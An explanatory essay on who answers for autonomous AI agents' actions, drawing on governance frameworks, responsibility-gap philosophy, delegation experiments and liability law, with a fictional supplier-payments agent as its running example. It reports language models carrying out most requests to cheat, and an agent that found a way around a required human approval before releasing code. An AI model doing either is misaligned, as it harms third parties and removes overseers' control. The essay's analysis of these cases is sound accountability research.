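# Accountability for the actions of autonomous AI systems, and tracing controls to risks and evidence

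## What accountability, control and traceability mean

Accountability for autonomous AI systems concerns who must explain and answer for an AI agent's action when no person told it to take that step. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, for example by searching a database, changing a record or paying a bill. When a person approves a payment and signs the form, the organisation knows who answers for it. When an agent pays, there may be no such person, and several firms may have contributed to the system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, gives two reasons why existing arrangements suit agents poorly. Companies tied responsibilities to fixed workflows, which an agent need not follow,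 and accountability is diffused across the many parties involved over an agent's life.

An organisation that lets an AI agent act will usually take measures against the agent's mistakes. Sooner or later, a manager, an auditor or a court will ask what each measure is for and how anyone knows it works. To answer, the organisation needs records that link each measure to the risks it addresses and to evidence that it works. "Traceability" can mean either these links or the link between an action and the person behind it, which can be confusing.

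### Agents, autonomy and action-space

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, as IMDA acknowledges, though most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent if it works in a loop. The system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A program that sends one prompt to a language model and prints the reply has no loop, so the report does not count it as an agent.

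The language model plans. Software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. Another layer, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools, memory and services.

Reid and colleagues caution that words like "plan" and "decide", which usually describe people, have a limited meaning when applied to AI agents. Saying that an agent "plans" means only that people would associate its outputs with planning if a human had produced them. It does not imply that the agent has understanding, intent or moral agency.

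A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Each month the agent handles 10,000 invoices, edits supplier records where details have changed, and sends one bank transfer per invoice. The average transfer is $4,000, so the agent pays out about $40 million a month. The company can restore a supplier record from backup if the agent damages it, but nobody can recall a transfer once it has settled.

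On one turn of the loop, the agent might open an invoice, look up the supplier and find that the bank details on the invoice differ from those on file. It then plans again and could query the change, update the record or pay the old account. No programmer decided in advance which it would choose for this invoice.

How much can go wrong depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. An agent's tools and its permissions on those tools determine its action-space, the range of actions open to it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides and executes steps without human instruction or approval. IMDA illustrates both properties with a software engineering agent. Such an agent would have high autonomy but a very small action-space if it were told to use its own judgement inside a sandbox, a sealed environment where its code cannot affect any other system. The worst it could do there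 is waste time. If it instead had write access to the company's live database, a detailed procedure to follow, and a person approving each step, its autonomy would be low, but it could still delete customer data if that person approved the wrong step. An agent that operates a whole computer and browser has an even larger action-space, since it can take any action that a person at the keyboard could.

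For autonomy, IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. Applied to the payments agent, they look like this:

| Level of involvement | What a person does | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | A clerk approves each look-up, edit and transfer |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | A clerk approves each edit and each transfer |
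| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A clerk approves transfers above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, may audit afterwards | A clerk looks through a sample at month's end |

The agent's action-space is the same in every row. It can edit records and send money. From the top row to the bottom, the number of payments that a particular person approved falls from 10,000 a month to none.

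### What it is to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the usage in much political talk, where "accountable" is a word of praise close to "transparent" or "well run". Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a definition that could be used to check whether a given official or body is accountable. His definition is not specific to government and applies fairly easily to companies.

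In Bovens's definition, the actor can be a person or an organisation, but the forum has to be a specific party, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Publishing information to everyone is transparency, which may help a forum but does not provide one. The obligation can be formal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The actor gives the account after acting, so asking staff for their views before an agent goes live is consultation, which is good but which Bovens would not count as accountability. He does accept that expecting to give an account can also influence the actor beforehand.

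Scholars have argued most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from providing information voluntarily. He chose the word "consequences" as milder than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because forums sometimes reward. A consequence can be a fine, a disciplinary measure, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose it.

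"Responsibility" can mean three related things, which need to be distinguished. Suppose a fraudster sends the fictional company a forged invoice with new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays $4,000.

*Causal responsibility* lies with everyone whose conduct contributed to the loss, including the fraudster, the agent, and the engineer who gave the agent permission to edit records.

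*Moral blame* also requires, roughly, that someone knew or should have known better and could have acted otherwise. The fraudster is to blame by this standard, though the engineer may not be.

*Legal liability* is the obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It depends on the applicable law and contracts, and some laws impose it on parties who did nothing wrong.

A person can be accountable for something without having caused it, being to blame for it or being liable for it. If the company has made a payments manager answerable to the finance director for the agent, she has to explain the $4,000 even though she never touched the invoice, did nothing blameworthy and owes nobody money. The finance director may well conclude that she ran things properly, but she was still accountable because she had to explain what happened and have her conduct judged.

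The ideas overlap. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who says that accountability involves, among other things, establishing facts and assigning causality. The causal inquiry is therefore part of the forum's work. Bovens's list of consequences includes civil remedies and criminal penalties.

The agent could do some of this itself. It can produce an explanation of the payment and answer as many questions as the finance director has. Those answers may not match the process that led to the transfer, which is a reason to keep records that do not depend on the agent's own account. Even if they did match, the agent would owe nobody an explanation, since it holds no post and has made no commitment. It also has no salary, savings, licence or career to lose, so it is hard to say what consequence it could face.

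A company can switch an agent off, and a developer can train the model with penalties until it behaves better, but these measures seem more like repairs than sanctions. They do resemble discipline, and learning from failure is one of the three perspectives from which Bovens assesses accountability arrangements. But switching the agent off burdens the company that was using it, and brings that company no nearer to getting its $4,000 back.

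The word "agent" can mislead, because in political science an agent is someone to whom a principal delegates a task and who then answers for it, as a minister answers to parliament. An AI agent takes on the task but does not answer for it. The actor in the accountability relationship therefore has to be a person or an organisation, and the obvious candidate is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. Some philosophers doubt that this is always fair and speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine chose the action.

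### Risk, control and evidence

Blaming the agent will not satisfy the finance director, so the payments manager has to explain what the company thought could go wrong, what it did about it, and why it believed that was enough. Each of these has a technical name.

The *risk* is what could go wrong. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the international standard for software life cycle processes known as 12207, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be good or bad, but with agents the concern is harm. A note in the final draft of the standard's second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), adds that people often express risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. Suppose one invoice in every thousand would lead the agent to pay the wrong account. The result would be 10 wrong transfers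 a month, or $40,000 at the average size.

A *control* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or detects it. This definition is deliberately broad. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the SP 800-53 catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, counts administrative and physical measures as well as technical ones. For agents, IMDA highlights access controls, which limit what the agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour before, during or after an action; and human approvals. A control can reduce an agent's action-space, for example by removing the tool that edits supplier records, or its autonomy, for example by requiring a clerk to confirm every change of bank details.

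Controls rarely remove a risk completely. If the clerk's check stops eight of the ten wrong transfers, the other two, which come to $8,000 a month, are the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place. NIST's options for responding to a risk apply again to this remainder. The company can strengthen its controls, share or transfer the risk (through insurance, for example), avoid it by not letting the agent send money at all, or accept it with a justification. Acceptance connects risk management to accountability, because somebody has to decide that $8,000 a month is tolerable, and that person can be asked why.

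The figure of eight in ten is only as reliable as the evidence for it. When NIST discusses what buyers should require of a system, it uses "evidence" to mean grounds for confidence that a required function is in place and that it is strong enough, which includes how well it resists tampering and bypass. Evidence that a function is in place often doesn't show how strong it is. A policy document can show that someone wanted a check on changed bank details, and a settings file can show that the check is switched on, but neither supports the figure of eight in ten. For that, the company would need something like a trial with planted false invoices or a careful count of real ones.

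### Two kinds of traceability

Software engineers and security specialists both use the word "traceability", and they mean different links by it.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the engineers' definition of traceability from the 12207 standard, the "degree to which a relationship can be established among two or more logical entities". The definition applies especially to entities of which one precedes the other, such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks. In the payments example, a trace would start from the risk of paying a fraudster, pass to the check on changed bank details, and end at the trial that tested the check. Azarang also cites a related definition from configuration management, the degree to which each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. This gives a useful test for controls. If a control isn't linked to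 any risk, nobody has recorded why the company has it. A risk with no linked control is either an oversight or something the company chose to accept, and the record should show which. The usual tool for laying out these links is a table called a traceability matrix.

NIST applies the terms to actions. Its design principle of accountability and traceability, SA-8(22) in the catalogue, is that one should be able to trace security-relevant actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". According to NIST, the system must identify that entity uniquely, record the relevant sequence of actions in an audit trail, and protect the trail against unauthorised access and alteration. Giving each component only the privileges it needs also helps, because fewer entities could then have taken a given action.

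The phrase "on whose behalf" is harder to apply when an agent acts. The bank's records may show that a transfer came from a software account such as "payments-agent". If the trail stops there, it identifies only the software, which cannot answer for the transfer. In NIST's text the trail ultimately leads to users, but no user was at the keyboard when the agent sent a transfer at three in the morning. The trail presumably has to end with whoever authorised the agent to make payments of that kind.

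The payments manager needs both traces to account for the misdirected $4,000. From the trace from action to person, the finance director can see which run of the agent sent the money and on whose authority, but not whether the company had ever considered forged bank details or tested its check against them. The trace from control to risk and evidence records that, but it describes how the system was meant to work in general, so it cannot show whether the check ran on this invoice or who had turned it off the week before. The company needs the first trace to identify whom to question, and the second to judge what she did.

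Even with a complete set of links, someone must still judge whether the evidence supported the decision. Azarang separates provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability (how things relate) from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time licensed the step that someone took. Of the three, only justifiability is a test that a step can fail. His opening example is a software delivery pipeline that cleared an AI system for its next stage based on fourteen evidence records, all of which had an empty field where the system should have been identified. The pipeline's own checks missed this, but an outside tool that read the published records found that they did not show which system the evidence was about.

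## Whether autonomy leaves no one responsible

The payments manager has to explain the misdirected $4,000, but it is harder to say whether anyone at the company deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such cases leave a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
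2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee its particular acts.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

If all of these are true, there will be harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues for the premises about control and foresight. He starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

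Learning machines disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since installation, and its manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. More generally, programmers have less control over newer systems. They can read conventional code line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If the system also learns by trial and error while at work, it has to make some errors to improve. An autonomous agent may also act out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

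In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to weapons and adds the premise about the machine. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the AI does it.

Sparrow first considers the programmers, but they may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanding officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose its target, and the more a weapon chooses its own, the less fair it seems to blame the officer. Sparrow rules out the machine because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and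 punishment requires something that can suffer. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and that morality and law will therefore have to adapt.

Sparrow's argument needs a strong kind of autonomy. His aircraft acts on ends that are in some sense its own, and he accepts that existing weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The payments agent is autonomous only in the weaker sense that it carries out steps without approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The company decided that the agent should pay suppliers, and the agent worked out how. The comparison with long-range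 weapons therefore fits the payments agent fairly well. Matthias's worry about prediction remains, because it does not depend on the machine having ends of its own.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that "responsibility" covers several things, and that AI can threaten each of them for different reasons. They distinguish four gaps:

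| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the $4,000 payment |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to each other | A clerk cannot tell a supplier why its bank details changed |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions | A city council uses the agent, and the contractor who runs it will not disclose how it works |
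| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | The engineers care only about how many invoices the agent clears |

The argument from control and foresight concerns only culpability. It does not show that nobody can explain the payment or that nobody had a duty to prevent it. A company can do a good deal about both problems by appointing someone to answer for the agent and keeping adequate records, whatever philosophers decide about culpability.

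Santoni de Sio and Mecacci grant that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to follow the relevant human reasons and suit human capacities. They only sketch this proposal, and a company cannot yet use it to decide which culpability gaps it may accept.

### Foresight and the choice to delegate

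Blame plausibly requires control and foresight, but it matters how much of each. *Find the Gap*, a 2024 article on AI and responsible agency, points out that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among humans too. It argues that if any such gap removed responsibility, nobody could make sense of moral responsibility at all. A manager cannot predict everything her staff will do, but she is still sometimes to blame for how she trained or supervised them.

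What people need to foresee also matters. Unlike the lift's software, the language model inside an agent usually stays the same from one invoice to the next, so the company can test it in advance and estimate how often it makes mistakes. In the example, about two wrong transfers a month get past the clerk's check, but nobody knows which two. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic about lifts does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one.

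However, it seems that people can be to blame for a harm they could not specifically predict. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes does not know which of them will crash, but it is to blame if one does, because it chose to run the risk. Similarly, the payments manager could be to blame for letting the agent change bank details without any check, even though she could not have predicted the $4,000 payment. She would have a much better excuse if she had taken every reasonable precaution and the payment was one of the two that still got through. A culpability gap is therefore most likely when harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care.

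Some philosophers go further and hold that choosing to delegate makes a person responsible for whatever follows. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses Di Nucci's version of this view. In one example, a hospital's managers let a machine decide how to divide funds among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had allocated the funds themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why handing the decision to a machine should change that.

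Even Matthias concedes part of this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, though he calls that a different point. But blame for deciding to delegate is different from blame for the act that follows. Danaher replies to Di Nucci that a decision to delegate can be fully justified even when the outcome is not, as when two people in a dispute sensibly agree to an arbitrator who then rules badly. If the company was right to use the agent, it is still responsible for the wrong payments on Di Nucci's view, but whether it deserves any blame is less clear.

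Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" for what autonomous military machines do. A finance director could make a similar promise about the payments agent. She would then have to answer for what it did, and perhaps resign, but she would have no more control over it than before. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer would therefore still have some force, though less because she volunteered.

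### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that there is a responsibility gap, which is shared by pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma. If responsibility for a harm traces back to a human, there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

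This argument does little for the supplier who is still owed $4,000. Besides a correct target for blame, people want compensation, an explanation and some assurance that the same thing won't happen again. *Find the Gap* makes a related criticism, that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies the practice of holding people responsible. Its own answer is that this helps people become responsible agents, which would be a reason to care when the practice stops working.

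According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller agree that responsibility gaps occur but think society can accept them. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and people do not conclude that building bridges is wrong. On this view, society owes it to its members to reduce the total risk from a technology and to minimise the risk of harm to each person. If engineers have made the failure rate as low as technologically feasible, an accident for which nobody is culpable is not a further moral problem.

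The comparison works only if people know what reasonable care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but that it is disputed whether anyone can set comparable ones for AI. They also worry that the more often designers and operators can legitimately escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent the next accident. This seems to me the best reason to worry about responsibility gaps, since it applies even if each excuse is a good one.

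Danaher welcomes responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something morally important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whichever she picks, and may suffer for it and face harsh blame. If a reliable machine makes such choices, nobody has to bear that burden, provided that people do not then look for a human to blame. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgement.

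Whether to pay a fraudster is not a tragic choice, so Danaher's argument gives the company no reason to welcome a responsibility gap. His argument also depends on confidence that the machine is reliable, and someone has to be responsible for that confidence. Danaher discusses the objection that people will abuse the excuse through "agency laundering", obscuring their part in a harm by handing the decision to another party.

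Another way to avoid a gap would be to blame the machine. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, a 2024 article, notes that writers in this debate mean different things by blame. Sparrow is mainly concerned with deserving punishment, while others mean being obliged to explain and justify one's conduct. A machine that cannot deserve punishment might still be blameworthy in a weaker sense. But blaming the payments agent in that sense would not give anyone at the company a reason to be more careful.

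### Experiments on delegation

These arguments barely address how people behave when they can delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. In their first study, 597 people in the US each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, up to 60 cents, whatever the dice had shown.

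One group reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program to report for them. Some wrote rules stating what the program should report for each number. Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with explicit rules, about 50% with training examples, and about 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

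The figure for the dial may somewhat understate people's honesty, because the researchers counted people as honest only if they chose the extreme setting for accuracy. Someone who left the dial near the middle out of indecision counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when they used the reported rolls as a continuous measure of honesty, and the dial results held when they changed its labels.

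Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague goal lets them profit from a lie without stating it. This is a problem for the argument from foresight, because people often give agents a goal and leave the means open. A manager who tells the payments agent to "clear the backlog by Friday", and would rather not know how, has chosen her ignorance, so she can hardly use it as an excuse.

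In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. In this study and another in which people reported income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

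The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. Still, the comparison suggests that when a company replaces clerks with agents, it may lose people who can refuse a dishonest instruction.

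Delegation between humans can also weaken people's scruples. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 study, cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose somebody to decide how much money to give away on their behalf, and tended to choose whoever would give least. But the 2022 study itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The effect of delegation therefore seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

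Laboratory tasks like these can show that vague goals make dishonest requests easier, but not how often this happens in a finance department. The participants in the die task played alone for pennies, and no supervisor was going to question them afterwards. An employee might be more dishonest under pressure to meet a target, or less dishonest when expecting an audit. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out collusion and other social complications, and that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. They do cite a case from business in which ride-sharing algorithms tasked with maximising profit urged drivers to relocate, artificially creating surge prices.

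### Blaming the nearest person

The experiments concern what people ask for, not whom others blame when something goes wrong, and that blame may well fall on the wrong person. Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to Danaher, she argues that people unfairly blame the users of automated driving systems, who typically had no say in how the systems were designed or operated, rather than the companies that own and control the technology.

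Suppose the company has a clerk approve every transfer. With 10,000 transfers a month and about 160 working hours, she has less than a minute for each. She sees the agent's summary and a button. Only about one payment in a thousand is wrong, and she may come to trust the agent too much, a tendency called automation bias. When the $4,000 goes missing, the record will show her name beside the payment. She is partly causally responsible, since she could have rejected it, but she had very little chance to notice anything wrong.

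Sparrow recognised that a human approval may not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer labelled it hostile makes the final decision, but relies on the computer's information to make it. Reed and colleagues likewise warn that people may rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions, and they make the organisation responsible for preventing this through training and its own processes. In the clerk's case, that means asking who set her workload and who decided what she would see on the screen. An approval is good evidence that the approver is to blame only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

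A crumple zone can therefore hide a culpability gap, because the blame falls on someone who doesn't deserve it. It can also protect people who were at fault, because once the clerk has been blamed, nobody looks any further.

### Many hands and chains of agents

People looking for someone to hold responsible may find too many candidates. The "problem of many hands", which political theorists described long before modern AI, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. It can occur in bureaucracies and corporations without any computers, but AI adds more contributors. For a single automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data helped to train the system, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body.

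Knowledge is also spread across different organisations. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how others will use it, while the organisation using it knows the purpose but may not know the limitations. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have found them by examining one component alone.

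Chains of agents make this worse, since an agent can recruit other agents as assistants, including ones that its user has never heard of and would not trust. Suppose the company uses one supplier's agent to read invoices, a second supplier's to check bank details, and a third's to send the money. Each agent independently makes an error on one invoice in a thousand, and any error misdirects the payment. The company would have about 30 wrong transfers a month, worth $120,000, although each supplier could truthfully say that its agent had met a target of one error in a thousand.

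Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on what the people involved could have done. When more people contribute, more of them may have been able to act better, and several may each deserve some blame. In this case the suppliers kept their promises, but the company chose to combine the three agents and was in the best position to work out that their errors would add up. If it never did so, the company is to blame. But if the third agent had passed its task to a fourth without telling the company, the company might not have known that there were a fourth agent's errors to include.

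## Who answers in law when an agent causes harm

The supplier still owed $4,000 needs someone a court will order to pay, whoever deserves the blame. The agent cannot be ordered to pay because, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains, an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot enter into a contract, owe a duty of care or be sued for damages.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of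 the website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site.

*Moffatt* was an easy case, with one company and a chatbot that only gave information. The law firm Jones Walker points out in an article on Mondaq that the case was a simple consumer dispute and does not bind US courts. California has since put a similar idea into a statute, AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can no longer defend a civil claim there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and the statute does not make anyone liable without fault, so a claimant still has to prove an ordinary claim.

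### Contract and agency

The unpaid supplier has the simplest claim, because it had a contract with the company and delivered the goods. Paying a fraudster does not normally discharge the company's debt to the supplier. The supplier has to prove the contract and the missing payment, but not how the agent went wrong. The company then has to bear the loss or recover it from the fraudster or the firms that supplied the agent.

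Autonomy causes more trouble when agents make contracts themselves. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can bind a business to a deal that no human reviewed. A party can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake by showing that the other side knew of the mistake, but when software acts for both sides, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

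The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, describes the case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, so its software lost access to outside market prices. An algorithm belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, but a majority of the court held that they were binding. Because the algorithm was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing it, and the programmer had not known of any mistake. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened could only have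 thought it a gross error.

Neither approach suits AI agents very well. Suppose the payments agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, and they settle on $400,000 for a delivery worth $4,000. The programmers of the supplier's agent had no view about this delivery, so on the majority's approach nobody knew of a mistake and the contract stands, possibly even if the supplier's agent had written in its notes that the price was obviously wrong. IMDA adds that firms could use the unpredictability of their agents to disclaim responsibility. The minority's approach leads to a more sensible result here, but it makes commerce less certain, because the outcome would depend on what a court later considered reasonable.

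Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright points out that this disadvantages companies. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic of his own", but a company cannot use this defense for a tool.

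A firm that supplies AI can be an agent in the legal sense, because it is a legal person. In *Mobley v Workday*, a rejected job applicant argued that a hiring software vendor had acted as the employer's agent and was therefore liable for discrimination. A federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed. The Singapore group briefly considered whether a deployer might be liable for an AI agent's acts because it had authorised them, but set agency aside to focus on contract and tort.

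### Negligence

People outside a contract generally cannot enforce it. People who had never dealt with the company would probably have to sue for negligence if the payments agent accidentally published their home addresses. They would need to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused them a loss that was not too remote.

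Most claims can survive Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do, because courts require less foresight than he had in mind. A duty of care requires that some harm be foreseeable, and the remoteness rule limits damages to foreseeable types of harm, but the way the harm came about generally does not have to be foreseeable. In IMDA's example, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee that the agent would cause financial losses, through bad trades if nothing else. The theft would be an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm.

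The result depends on how broadly the court describes the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", it covers almost any mistake by a payments agent, but "theft from strangers" might well be unforeseeable. Some members of the Singapore group wanted to avoid this difficulty by arguing that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so those who build and use them have foreseen and accepted that risk. But a company can know that something will go wrong without knowing what to guard against. If it were liable for every surprise on this ground, negligence would come close to liability without fault.

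It is also unclear how much care is enough. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval for the release from the head of engineering, who was off work in a different time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step. The company had a sensible control in place, so it may not have been careless the first time, but it would be harder to excuse once such workarounds were well known.

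The group also disagreed about how much to expect of the developers of the underlying models. Some members thought they should only have to test for and guard against general risks, such as false outputs or data leaks, because developers cannot anticipate every use. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over the model.

Causation may be the hardest element to prove when a company uses agents from several suppliers. In the earlier example, three suppliers' agents each caused about 10 of the company's 30 wrong transfers a month. Without further evidence, the chance that a particular supplier caused a particular transfer is one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so a claim would fail against each supplier, even though one of them must have caused it. Records of each agent's steps could show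 which one did, if the claimant can get them.

Claimants often cannot prove what went wrong when an agent causes harm. Developers may refuse to disclose their code, and the code would not reveal what a model had learned. Some members therefore thought such proof nearly impossible. Others replied that difficulties of proof are nothing new, and that courts already have ways to divide liability between several parties at fault. That reply seems only partly successful, because rules for dividing liability are useful once a court knows who did what, but they do not help a claimant find out.

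### Defective products

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. It is unclear what counts as a defect in an AI agent. If a supplier promised no more than one error in a thousand invoices and kept that promise, a wrong payment might be one of the expected errors rather than evidence of a defect.

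There is also some doubt about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed without deciding whether they were right. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would remove the doubt by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow contexts and do not cover losses arising from AI.

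The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, as IMDA notes, imposes liability for defects in AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

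These rules could help someone injured by an AI system, but they would not help the company or its unpaid supplier. The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury and certain damage to property or data, but it does not cover purely financial loss.

Some members of the Singapore group looked to a much older form of strict liability, or liability without fault. *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, established that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land can be liable if it escapes, even if they took care. These members thought the escape was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others did not want to class agents as dangerous things. The analogy seems to fit an agent that breaks out of a sandbox better than one that misuses access its deployer gave it.

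### A worked example from Singapore

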